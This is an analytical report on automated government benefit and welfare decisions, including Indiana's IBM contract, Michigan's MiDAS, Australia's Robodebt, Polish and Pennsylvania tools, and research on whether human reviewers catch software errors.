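Indiana replaced IBM's system with what it called a hybrid, which kept the paperless files, online applications and most of IBM's subcontractors. The state took over as manager and moved decisions back to local offices, where claimants could again meet staff in person. Cases went to teams in each county instead of workers across the state, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *Indiana cancels $1.3B welfare contract*. The agency did not go back to a single caseworker for each claimant. A county team is a compromise, since its members can cover for each other but are more likely than a statewide pool to have seen the file before.

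Food assistance in the converted counties began to recover around the time IBM agreed to a repair plan in July 2009. By 2012 the backlog had fallen by 81% since the end of the contract, according to a statement by Daniels in The Indiana Lawyer's *Ruling for IBM likely first act in legal epic*. Daniels, who was defending his own reform, credited the change of contractor. But much of the technology stayed in place during the recovery, which suggests that electronic files and online forms did not cause the damage on their own. It is unclear which of the other changes helped most, because the state changed management, the organisation of work and staff numbers at the same time.

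The improvement was expensive. Judge Riley, in *Int'l Bus. Machs. Corp. v. State*, upheld more than $103 million in damages for the higher cost of subcontractors, about a fifth of the saving that the governor's office had predicted for the decade. A further $4.1 million was for overtime, which the Associated Press reported in *Judge* (2017) that the state had claimed for employees who reviewed and corrected the system's problems. In *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana*, Justice David (2019) puts the final award at $78.2 million after subtracting what the state owed IBM. One judge dissented because he thought the state was charging IBM for a different system that needed more people and more office space.

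The state hired 48 eligibility workers in the spring of 2009 to rescue the original system, and created 50 management posts after the contract ended. It asked IBM to pay the salaries for both groups, a total of $36.5 million. The courts refused because they found no evidence that IBM's breach had made the 48 workers necessary, and held that adding the 50 managers essentially returned the state to its staffing levels before the contract.

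## Removing the check before a penalty: Michigan and Australia

In Indiana, a state employee still made the final decision on each claim, but Michigan and Australia used software to demand money from people before any official had examined the evidence. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to accuse claimants of fraud. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's benefits department used a scheme that became known as Robodebt to reclaim supposed overpayments. Both relied partly on averaging people's income over a period, which made those who had worked for only part of it appear to have earned money throughout.

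### Michigan's layoffs

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency lost a third of its staff a year before MiDAS began to handle claims. Its head, Steve Arwood, testified to a state Senate committee that the agency had to cut its workforce from 1,200 to 800 in October 2012, according to Associated Press' *Michigan agency defends handling of unemployment fraud* (2013). Those who left included 20 people whose main job was to attend fraud hearings. Wyant (2012), in *Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency set to layoff 432 employees*, breaks the cuts down into 255 permanent and 177 temporary staff, which were expected to save about $35 million a year.

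Bridge Michigan, a local news outlet, writes that the software in effect replaced these people. The state said at the time that it was cutting jobs because unemployment had fallen, and the federal government pays states less to run the benefit when fewer people need it. CNNMoney's *Michigan to lay off 400 unemployment workers* (2012) reports that about half of all states faced similar cuts, and that Michigan had hired many of the temporary workers only for the recession. The state had ordered MiDAS in August 2011, so managers knew the software was coming when they planned the layoffs. But the funding cut is enough to explain the layoffs, and there is little evidence that the agency dismissed people because it expected software to do their work.

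MiDAS also decided more fraud cases in two years than the agency had handled in either of the two previous decades, according to *Automated Stategraft* by Kohl, a law professor who has represented claimants.

The agency had already given up some of its checks after the layoffs, when Arwood told staff to skip fraud hearings if less than $15,000 was at stake. In one case, a judge threw out penalties of up to $12,000 because the state sent no one to defend its finding (DeSantis, 2013, *Employers*). Arwood withdrew the instruction in April 2013 after senators objected. The agency did not rehire anyone, but expected a reorganisation to give the remaining staff time for hearings.

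### How MiDAS found fraud

A claimant who receives too much money has committed fraud only if they meant to mislead the agency. MiDAS could not determine a claimant's intent. It applied "logic trees", if-then rules that the agency wrote and the company FAST Enterprises coded. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes how these rules worked.

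MiDAS compared claims with the wages that employers reported, and sent the claimant a questionnaire if the two did not match. Claimants had 10 days to reply online or 14 days on paper. If they missed the deadline, the software recorded a finding of intentional fraud. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding even when the claimant also said the mistake was unintentional. The software usually made these decisions at night, and then demanded the overpayment and a penalty of two to four times that amount. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, the system took their tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of their wages.

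Many of these people had stopped claiming benefits long before and had no reason to expect a letter. Patti Jo Cahoo last received benefits in June 2013. In May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case against her, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. She did not answer, and a year later the agency demanded $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. Cahoo admitted deleting some of the agency's emails because she was no longer seeking benefits, which was careless but not evidence that she had lied about her claim.

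Averaging produced many of the mismatches. Employers reported wages by quarter, while claimants reported them by week. Suppose a worker earns $1,000 a week for five weeks, loses her job and claims benefits for the other eight weeks of the quarter. Her employer reports $5,000. Averaged over the quarter's 13 weeks, that is about $385 a week, so she appears to have hidden earnings in every week of her claim.

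The consulting firm CSG Government Solutions had recommended averaging when the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. It also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they considered the penalty too harsh. Staff had earlier been able to treat an overpayment as an honest mistake, and apparently did so often enough to worry the consultants. Their leniency may also have let some fraud through. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* reports that state auditors had found that the agency may have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments.

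CSG proposed that MiDAS suggest an outcome and an examiner review it, but the agency let the system decide many cases alone. Even under CSG's proposal, an examiner who disagreed with the software would have needed a manager's approval, so agreeing would have been quicker, as it was at the Swedish employment service.

### Missing records

MiDAS sometimes accused people of hiding facts that they had already reported. Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, told the agency that he had quit his job in August 2013, and the agency denied him benefits for that reason. MiDAS then found that he had committed fraud, but the agency's representative conceded at his hearing in April 2014 that he had not. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes his case and several like it.

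The agency had moved its records from a 30-year-old mainframe to MiDAS, and some documents were missing or unreadable afterwards. Staff scanned faxed forms into another system that MiDAS could not read, so the software could treat people who had replied by fax as if they had never replied.

Sorting out the old records took a lot of staff time. In September 2014, CSG reported that cases from the old system made up 33% of the agency's workload and that it expected the backlog to continue. In May it had reported that only two people were assigned to the converted cases about earned income, the kind that could lead to a fraud finding. The agency would neither confirm nor deny that the data transfer had failed, and it is unclear how many false accusations resulted from missing records.

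### Reconciling the error rates

The published figures for MiDAS differ widely because they cover different groups of cases.

| Group of fraud findings | Number of cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Computer decisions in the first state review, 2016 | 22,427 | 93% wrong |
| Computer decisions in the final review, 2017 | 40,195 | 85% reversed |
| Cases that the computer started and referred to an investigator, final review | 22,589 | 44% reversed |
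| Findings that claimants appealed, 2016 audit | not reported | judges affirmed 8% |

The 93% comes from the first review. Michigan Public's *State review* reports that the system had flagged 53,633 cases, but Associated Press (2017) noted that the state had examined fewer than half of them by then. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final figures. If the 40,195 computer decisions in the final review include all of those from the first, about 75% of the newly added ones were wrong, compared with 93% in the first review.

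The agency reversed 43,928 findings in total, according to SBAM, a Michigan small-business association. This is 70% of the 62,784 cases in the final review. Kohl applies the 93% rate to more than 60,000 findings, which would mean about 12,000 more false findings than the agency reversed.

The number of people wrongly accused is less certain. Kohl and Carr both put it at about 40,000. But in May 2017 the agency used the same figure for everyone whose cases it was reviewing, including people whose fraud findings it later confirmed. The final review covered 49,910 people, averaging 1.26 cases each. At that average, 43,928 false findings would correspond to about 35,000 people.

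The agency said that in most of the reversed fraud findings, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS may therefore have been right about many overpayments. But the mistake about intent multiplied the bill, so someone who owed $2,000 and had not intended fraud could face a demand for $10,000.

The 8% figure comes from the state auditor general and concerns people who appealed, so it is separate from the 7% of findings that survived the first review. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that judges reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the other 92%. Sending a case back does not clear the claimant, and people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Judges also upheld only 21% of the agency's decisions that did not involve fraud, so its decisions did badly on appeal in general.

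Few people appealed. The agency counted 4,955 fraud cases resolved on appeal and 62,784 in which nobody had appealed. Without the later review, most of the false findings would have stood.

### The return of human review

The agency stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases in August 2015. According to a later ruling in Cahoo's case by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, staff told the agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, that the system was finding fraud too often, and she ordered them to switch off its automated fraud decisions. In September the US Department of Labor wrote to her that an automated system was not allowed to make fraud determinations. She disputed this, but in November the department formally found that the practice had broken federal rules.

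Trained staff have made these decisions since then. Associated Press (2017) reported that the governor signed a law in January 2017 banning fraud findings without human verification. The same week, a federal judge ordered the state to stop collecting the disputed debts until staff had reviewed each one. The agency later said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. In January 2024 a court approved a further $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, or roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees.

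Checking the cases first would probably have cost less than the $40.8 million in refunds and settlement payments. MiDAS made the 40,195 decisions over about 22 months, or roughly 22,000 a year. At three hours per case and 1,200 productive hours per person, the agency would have needed 55 reviewers. The layoffs had been expected to save about $81,000 per post, so 55 people would have cost around $4.5 million a year, or $8 million over the 22 months. The cost might have been higher, because employers often failed to provide weekly wage records when the agency asked for them in 2017. But even twice as many reviewers would have cost less than half of what the refunds and settlements did.

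### Australia's averaged income

Australia made a similar mistake that affected many more people. Its Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, proposed Robodebt, and the social services minister put it forward as a budget measure in 2015. The government later set up a royal commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, into the scheme. The commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* summarises its July 2023 report.

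The department compared the income people had declared with tax records, in some cases going back to 2010. A difference can mean that someone hid earnings, or that the tax record covers months when they were not on benefits. Compliance officers used to investigate these differences by hand. They could contact the person and ask the employer for pay records showing when the money was earned. Robodebt replaced this investigation with a calculation that, as Information Age explains, divided the person's annual income by 26 to get a fortnightly income. It raised a debt if the result was higher than what the person had declared.

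An invented example shows how an honest person could end up in debt. Suppose someone earns A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year, a total of A$19,500, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. The benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100. This person had no income while claiming, declared none, and owes nothing. But A$19,500 divided by 26 is A$750, so the false debt is

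$$D = 13 \times 0.5 \times (750-100) = \text{A\$}4{,}225$$

Suppose someone else earned the same A$19,500 while claiming benefits and hid all of it. With an income of A$1,500 a fortnight, this person was not entitled to any benefit and owes A$7,150. Averaging again produces a debt of A$4,225 because the annual total is the same. That is too much for the honest person and too little for the other. The only way to tell them apart is to find out when each was paid.

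Under Robodebt, the people accused of owing money had to check the debts themselves. Anyone who disputed a debt might need payslips from a job they had left years before. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people during the scheme's online phase.

The scheme grew quickly without officers to slow it down. By late 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers. If an officer had spent one hour on each notice, the department would have needed about 870 full-time officers, or 2,600 at three hours each. It therefore could not have checked each case properly at this speed without hiring a very large number of people.

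### The savings and the repayments

Most of the budgeted savings were money that the department expected to recover from benefit recipients. *Robodebt*, a page by the Australian Greens, a political party that opposed the scheme, puts the forecast at A$1.7 billion over five years. The chapter on the scheme's economic costs in the Commission's report covers the "unreality" of the projected savings.

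A savings forecast of this kind gives an agency little reason to look for errors. Managers can see the backlog when a benefits office cuts too many caseworkers, but when software raises a false debt and the person pays it, the payment counts towards the savings target as if the debt were real.

Automation also changes which debts are worth pursuing. Suppose a manual check costs A$350. An agency would lose money by investigating overpayments smaller than that, so it would ignore most of them. If software can raise a debt for A$5, even a small discrepancy looks profitable. Some of those discrepancies are real overpayments, and recovering them was a legitimate reason to automate. But the cost fell largely because the department stopped checking whether the debt existed.

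The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It recovered over A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023), or almost A$2,000 each on average. Information Age's higher figure of 526,000 people includes everyone who received a debt notice. The government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020 and reduced all debts based on averaging to zero. These sums overlap, so adding them would exaggerate the cost. The inquiry had a budget of about A$30 million, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024).

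It is unclear how many staff the government added because of the scandal. The Commission recommended more social workers and more face-to-face help but gave no number. In its *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024), the Australian Government accepted both recommendations only "in principle", listed them as ongoing, and did not say how many people it had hired.

### Whether reviewers would have caught the errors

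IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* says the Commission concluded that removing the human element was "a key factor in the harm" that Robodebt did. This is convincing if it means that officers used to collect evidence and the software did not, but less convincing as a claim about the number of staff. Averaging did not comply with the Social Security Act, so if the department had hired 870 officers and told them to approve debts based on averages, they would have approved the same unlawful debts.

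An officer who obtained payslips would usually have seen whether the debt was real, without needing legal training. But the officer would have needed permission to drop the case and time to wait for the documents.

In Michigan, the agency reversed 85% of the fraud findings the computer made alone, compared with 44% of those that also involved an investigator. Human involvement may have prevented many errors, but the cases were not assigned at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start. For example, claimants who never replied may have been more common in the computer-only cases.

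It is also doubtful how much some of the people in the second group had done. The agency's records could be ambiguous even in a single case. An official testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff in Cahoo's case. But in the log, each of the final steps was marked "batch", which meant that the software had acted. The steps were seconds apart, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

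When staff did decide, they used the same logic trees as MiDAS. The effect is visible in the agency's review of these cases. Halfway through, it had reversed 6,872 of 14,454 findings, or 47.5% (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). In 72% of the reversals, the original decision had relied on wages averaged over a quarter. Without averaging, the reversal rate would have been about 13%, assuming those cases had no other fault.

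So a bad rule seems to explain most of the errors that remained after staff became involved. Better reviewing could have prevented many of the others. In 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, and in 7.5% it used information that had arrived after the original decision. A reviewer with enough time could have called the claimant or checked the file again before the agency imposed a penalty.

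A reviewer who saw only the software's screen would also have missed some of these errors. Kester's reviewer would have needed access to the old records, and a reviewer looking for a faxed form would have needed to know to search the other system. Grant Bauserman's case suggests that even asking the right people was not enough. He and his former employer both told the agency, in reply to its questionnaire, that he had not worked there at the time, according to FindLaw, which publishes court rulings. He still had to sue, and his class action led to the $20 million settlement.

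Lack of authority was another problem. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former head of the agency, testified that the agency ignored his advice against the logic trees for fraud. Employees in the unit that collected overpayments were in regular contact with people MiDAS had accused, but could do nothing about the accusations. The unit's head had no power to stop a collection. Her staff told people who called about a fraud finding to hang up and ring customer service, because the agency did not allow them to transfer the call.

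### The feedback that disappeared

A caseworker who investigates a suspicious case usually finds out whether the suspicion was right. If most of the people she phones can explain the difference in their income, she learns within weeks that the rule for selecting cases is poor, and she can tell her manager. MiDAS counted a failure to reply as fraud, so a claimant whose questionnaire went to the wrong address got the same record as a guilty one, and unanswered cases could not show that the rule was poor. By Mendyk's account, her questionnaires went to an old address, and the state took almost $6,000 from her before she learned of the findings. She had misreported her wages, though she said it was by mistake.

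Rising revenue could also look like proof that the system worked. Michigan's fund for penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public. Some of this growth could have come from better detection, which the state had paid for. Only a check of individual cases could have shown how much came from people who had done nothing wrong, though a random sample would have been enough. If 85% of the computer's decisions were wrong, a reviewer checking ten at random would have expected to find eight or nine errors.

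Appeals provided some feedback, but slowly. Michigan judges were blaming MiDAS for false findings by the spring of 2014, more than a year before the agency switched off its automated decisions. By April 2015, more than 26,000 appeals of all kinds were waiting for a hearing. The 20 employees who had specialised in attending fraud hearings might have noticed the pattern and reported it, but the agency had laid them off in 2012. The agency had promised to send a fraud specialist to hearings about amounts of $3,500 or more, so somebody may have heard the judges' criticism, but Moffet-Massey testified that she had not been aware of any problems beyond an occasional "hiccup".

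Australia's department also received warnings that it did not act on. Members of the tribunal that reviews benefit decisions rejected income averaging in numerous cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the scheme continued until 2019. A tribunal can cancel one person's debt while the software raises thousands more by the same method. Someone in the department has to read the ruling, recognise that it applies to every debt calculated that way, and persuade a senior official to stop using the method.

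Several recommendations in the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) deal with this gap. The Commission wanted the department's successor, Services Australia, to bring important tribunal decisions to senior officials' attention, consult frontline staff when designing new programmes, and give them a better way to report problems. It also recommended that a public body audit automated decisions. By November 2024 the government considered the two recommendations on frontline staff implemented, while work on an auditing body was still under way.

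These reforms may help officials stop a faulty scheme sooner. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, argues that the changes since Robodebt protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes of such failures. The reforms may also fall short because frontline staff can report only what they see. If software handles a case from the first letter to the final payment, staff may never see it unless the person affected complains.

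## Why reviewers miss the software's errors

An agency can employ enough reviewers and give them time to read each file, and they may still miss most of the software's errors. Quality reviews at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, for example, did not appreciably change how often courts overturned its decisions.

A reviewer can accept a wrong output or spoil a correct one. If $p$ is the share of outputs that are wrong, $k$ the share of those that reviewers correct, and $c$ the share of correct outputs that they make wrong, the error rate after review is

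$$E = p(1-k) + (1-p)\,c$$

Suppose software gets 10% of cases wrong, and reviewers correct half of these errors but wrongly change 2% of the correct outputs. The error rate falls from 10% to 6.8%. Hiring more reviewers lowers it further only if they then catch more errors or wrongly change fewer correct outputs. Automation bias, prejudice, time pressure and the personal consequences of disagreeing with the software can all prevent this.

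### Automation bias

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews earlier research on two kinds of mistake caused by automation bias, the undue acceptance of a machine's output. People make an omission error when they overlook a problem because the software did not flag it, as a benefits officer might by never opening an unflagged claim. They make a commission error when they act on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, as an officer might by stopping a payment because the software labelled it as fraud.

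Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from aircraft cockpits and medical diagnosis, where a person could in principle find the right answer. When the task is to predict what someone will do, researchers more often find algorithm aversion, in which people ignore a system's advice, typically after seeing it make a mistake. Checking whether a claimant earned too much last month is like a diagnosis, while a fraud-risk score is a prediction. Most of the experiments below use predictions, so they may understate automation bias in ordinary eligibility checks.

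In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether professionals correct discriminatory AI advice. Most of the researchers worked at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. They then trained models to predict each person's performance from details such as age, education and an interview score. A "generic" version, which also used gender and nationality, strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

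In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between pairs of these people 12 times, as if deciding whom to hire or lend money to. Their pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had performed. About a third decided alone, a third saw the fair system's advice, and a third saw the generic system's advice. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the advice could lead them to discriminate.

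The professionals followed neither system closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, close to chance. Most would have earned significantly more by following every recommendation, so Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion.

But the discriminatory advice still did harm. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. Those who saw the fair advice showed no such preference, while the generic advice led professionals to discriminate against both women and Italians.

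EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, stresses that people were just as likely to follow either system. This is correct, but readers could easily conclude that people followed both closely. The experiment is better evidence that even a weak influence on decisions can lead to discrimination. If biased advice raised the share of men chosen from 50% to 55% in 10,000 choices between equally good men and women, 500 more women would lose out, even though most decisions would stay the same.

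The experiment also shows why an employer that judges software only by its accuracy might prefer the biased system. The generic models, which discriminated, predicted performance with an accuracy of about 91%, compared with 85% for the fair models, although the researchers did not check this on separate data.

Earlier Dutch experiments, which Gaudeul and colleagues cite, found no automation bias either. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc showed 605 people a prediction of a teacher's performance along with other evidence that contradicted it. They told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. The first group followed the prediction no more than the second. However, this comparison tests whether people trust software more than they trust an expert. Both groups could have relied too much on the prediction and produced the same result.

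Practice alone may not help reviewers much. Walter (2023), in a policy brief, cites an online laboratory experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants could not identify and improve incorrect recommendations. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes what may be the same experiment, and reports that people did not learn to disregard poor advice over several rounds, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

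Advice from a language model may be even more persuasive. According to OwnYourAI's *The Overreliance Trap*, 528 people who screened job applications with a racially biased language model reproduced its bias almost perfectly. OwnYourAI is a vendor summarising other people's research for potential customers, so its account deserves some caution. The result differs greatly from that of the Commission's experiment, but the difference could be due to the participants, how they were paid, the task or the kind of AI.

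### Advice that fits a stereotype

Reviewers may accept advice selectively, when it confirms what they already believe about a group. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. In their second experiment, with 904 people, they varied a teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference.

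Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then repeated the test with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, who showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The civil servants took part soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents, many from ethnic minorities, of childcare benefit fraud. The researchers think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but they could not test it, and officials may also be more careful in an experiment about prejudice than when they are busy at work.

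Professional judgement can have a similar effect to prejudice. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock predictive policing system, varying whether the advice matched the officers' intuition and whether it came with an explanation. Officers trusted and followed advice that agreed with their own judgement, and the explanations did not affect their trust.

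An officer with good judgement could reject a faulty recommendation, but one who shared the software's mistake would accept it, perhaps with more confidence than before. Software that learned from the same office's past decisions may have picked up some of the staff's mistakes. Suppose the software and a reviewer are each wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 1% of cases. If the reviewer shares half of the software's errors, both are wrong in 5%.

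Reviewers may also correct errors in only one direction. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on judges in Maryland, who received recommended sentences that were sometimes wrong because of human mistakes. The judges were more likely to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient towards violent offenders, and tended to discount those that were too harsh. In a benefits office, a reviewer who believed that most claimants exaggerate could do the opposite, catching wrongly approved claims but accepting wrongful refusals. The office's overall correction rate could then look respectable even if few wrongful refusals were corrected.

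### Time pressure and the cost of disagreeing

Time pressure and complex tasks can increase reliance on software, according to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite. US patent examiners made weaker decisions when they had less time, even though no software was recommending an outcome. Lack of time therefore weakens review apart from any effect of automation bias.

Software can take up the time meant for reviewing it. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, report on two years of fieldwork at a child welfare agency. Caseworkers had to collect information about families, enter it into algorithms, and repair the disruption when the tools malfunctioned, under the same limits on time and resources. An agency that plans for 30 minutes of review per case could get much less if reviewers spend part of it correcting the data.

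Even a reviewer with enough time may have good personal reasons to agree with the software. Suppose an official suffers a penalty $b_0$ for accepting an output that proves wrong, and a penalty $b_1$ for an override that proves wrong. An override also takes extra effort, $e$. If the official thinks the output has a probability $q$ of being wrong, overriding it is in their interest only if

$$q > \frac{b_1+e}{b_0+b_1}$$

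If both kinds of mistake carry equal penalties and overriding takes no extra effort, the official should override any output that is more likely wrong than right. But suppose a mistaken override harms the official three times as much as a mistaken acceptance, which a manager can blame on the software, and the extra effort of overriding is a fifth as bad for the official as a mistaken acceptance. The official should then override only when at least 80% sure that the software is wrong. An official who was 70% sure would accept the output despite not trusting it.

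Even small administrative rules can discourage reviewers from overruling the software. The Swedish employment service, for example, requires a written justification. Deadlines and productivity targets discourage reviewers further if the extra work counts against them.

Loyalty to an employer can discourage overrides too. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their participants, who saw their role as representing the employer's perspective and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. When fairness conflicted with the company's interests, they put the company first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override AI, and complained that they rarely learned whether a decision had turned out well. Thirteen volunteers are too few to estimate how common these attitudes are, but the attitudes help explain why a warning about discrimination had so little effect.

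### Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, each with different access to help. Staff could change a profile but rarely did, which at first looks like automation bias.

HIIG, a German institute for research on the internet and society, describes how staff collected some of the data in a computer-based interview. The questions sounded open, but each answer had to fit a preset option. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work, for example, had 22 options. The software then calculated a score and assigned a profile. About 2% of unemployed people were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, people in profile III were excluded from most programmes and could not appeal.

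AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* describes an official evaluation in which 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work and 80% wanted to change it. Many officials therefore probably accepted profiles for reasons other than trust in the software.

Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that research on oversight has focused too much on people's cognitive limits. Her study of the Polish system found that policy, the organisation of the job centres, professional norms and the technology also shaped how staff supervised the system. For instance, the government kept the scoring rules secret, so an official who thought a profile was wrong could not easily point to the faulty step. Even a better profile might only have allowed someone to apply for help that was unavailable, since fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people received a place on any programme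 in 2011, before profiling began.

The number of changed profiles may also understate how often staff disagreed with the software, because an official who expected an unhelpful result could choose a different answer during the interview. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which child welfare workers manipulated a tool's inputs because they knew its limitations. If Polish staff did the same, they corrected the software without recording an override. This could help the person being interviewed but would also hide the fault from anyone monitoring the system.

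### Pennsylvania's child welfare hotline

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did resist faulty scores. They answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses records from several public agencies to score each case from 1 to 20. One of its two models estimates how likely a child is to be placed outside the home, and the other estimates how likely the county is to receive another call about the child. The screener sees the highest score that either model gives any child in the case. If the placement score is 18 or more, the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

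A technical fault then created an unplanned test. Some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the tool could treat a family as having no history of a problem when the records showed one. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones screeners had seen. Most were the same or close, but some differences were large enough to change whether a supervisor had to approve closing the case.

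Screeners changed their decisions noticeably after the tool arrived, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to disagree. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change in racial or socioeconomic disparities.

One likely reason is that screeners had heard the call and could look at the family's records, so they could form a view that did not depend on the score. Involving a supervisor may also have helped because, although it takes extra effort, it shares the blame if the decision goes wrong. The county also expected screeners to use their judgement, because the score covered only some of the reasons for investigating a family.

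The study measured whether screeners' decisions matched the corrected score better than the faulty one. It could not show whether each decision was right for the child, because the corrected score could also be wrong. The fault stayed in the software for some time after launch. Good decisions in individual cases can limit the damage from a fault without anyone noticing it.

Pennsylvania's screeners and Polish job centre staff worked under such different conditions that neither case shows how often officials generally catch errors. But automation bias alone does not easily explain the difference between them. The Polish staff had a low opinion of their tool and still seldom changed its output, while the Pennsylvania screeners used theirs and disagreed with it selectively.

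### Missing information in AI summaries

Language models make omission errors more likely, because reviewers can't tell from a summary what it has left out. Moon and colleagues tested language models with a large Canadian child welfare agency that worried it was staying involved with some families for too long. They used Llama 3.1, an open language model, and a program that groups texts by topic to track whether families were meeting the goals in their service plans.

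The tools could help staff notice gaps in routine progress, but they missed developments that required social work training to recognise. Practitioners most wanted help with these, and a reviewer who read only the output would have no reason to look for them. The tools used Llama 3.1, which dates from 2024, and newer models may do better. However, the researchers chose a model that could run locally because the case notes were highly sensitive, and other agencies may also have to use models less capable than the best available.

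In England, managers may not know which documents need checking. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people about AI in local government, focusing on services for children with special educational needs. Participants said that council staff were secretly using ChatGPT and entering sensitive case notes. One said the council had well over a thousand ChatGPT users a month. Interviews cannot establish how common the practice is across England, and many of these users may have had harmless reasons. But if a caseworker pastes an AI summary into a file without saying so, a supervisor will probably read it as the caseworker's own account and have no reason to compare it with the original notes.

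### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green thinks these weaknesses make many oversight rules worse than useless. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of guidance, and ten documents about two controversial kinds of risk assessment, one of which is the Allegheny tool.

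Policies that permit an algorithm on condition that a human checks it assume that the person can catch its mistakes. Green argues that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot do so reliably. If he is right, these policies give the public a false sense of security. A government can then adopt a system it could not otherwise justify, and when the system fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved its output.

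Michigan reversed 85% of the fraud findings that its computer system had made alone. Even if reviewers had corrected half of the wrong findings and left all the correct ones alone, more than 40% of the decisions would still have been wrong. An agency with a system this inaccurate needs to stop using it. A rule requiring human review might have made Michigan's system look acceptable for longer.

Green's claim about the research is harder to accept in full. The Pennsylvania screeners reduced the effect of faulty scores, and reviewers can be useful without being reliable. It is also difficult to prove that oversight rules lead governments to adopt bad systems. A survey of policies can show what they require, but researchers would also need to know which systems agencies would have rejected if they could not promise human review.

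Green defines human oversight as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision or prediction. His criticism therefore does not apply to random quality sampling, or to analysts who monitor the whole system and can switch it off. He would still allow human oversight and algorithms, but would require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable and provide evidence that any proposed human review works. The public would have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the algorithm.

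### The case for reviewing fewer cases

Human decisions are inconsistent, so adding a person to good software can make the decisions worse. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite decades of research in which statistical models predicted outcomes better than human experts. People often predict more accurately when they see a model's prediction, but still do worse than the model alone. Green also acknowledges evidence that algorithms can make some policy-relevant predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants.

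Overrides can also introduce unfairness. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies that found that risk scores reduced the number of defendants American judges kept in jail before trial by less than expected or not at all, largely because judges varied in how far they followed the scores. In one of these studies, the racial gap in detention grew after judges began receiving the scores, partly because they overrode low and moderate scores more often for black defendants than for white ones.

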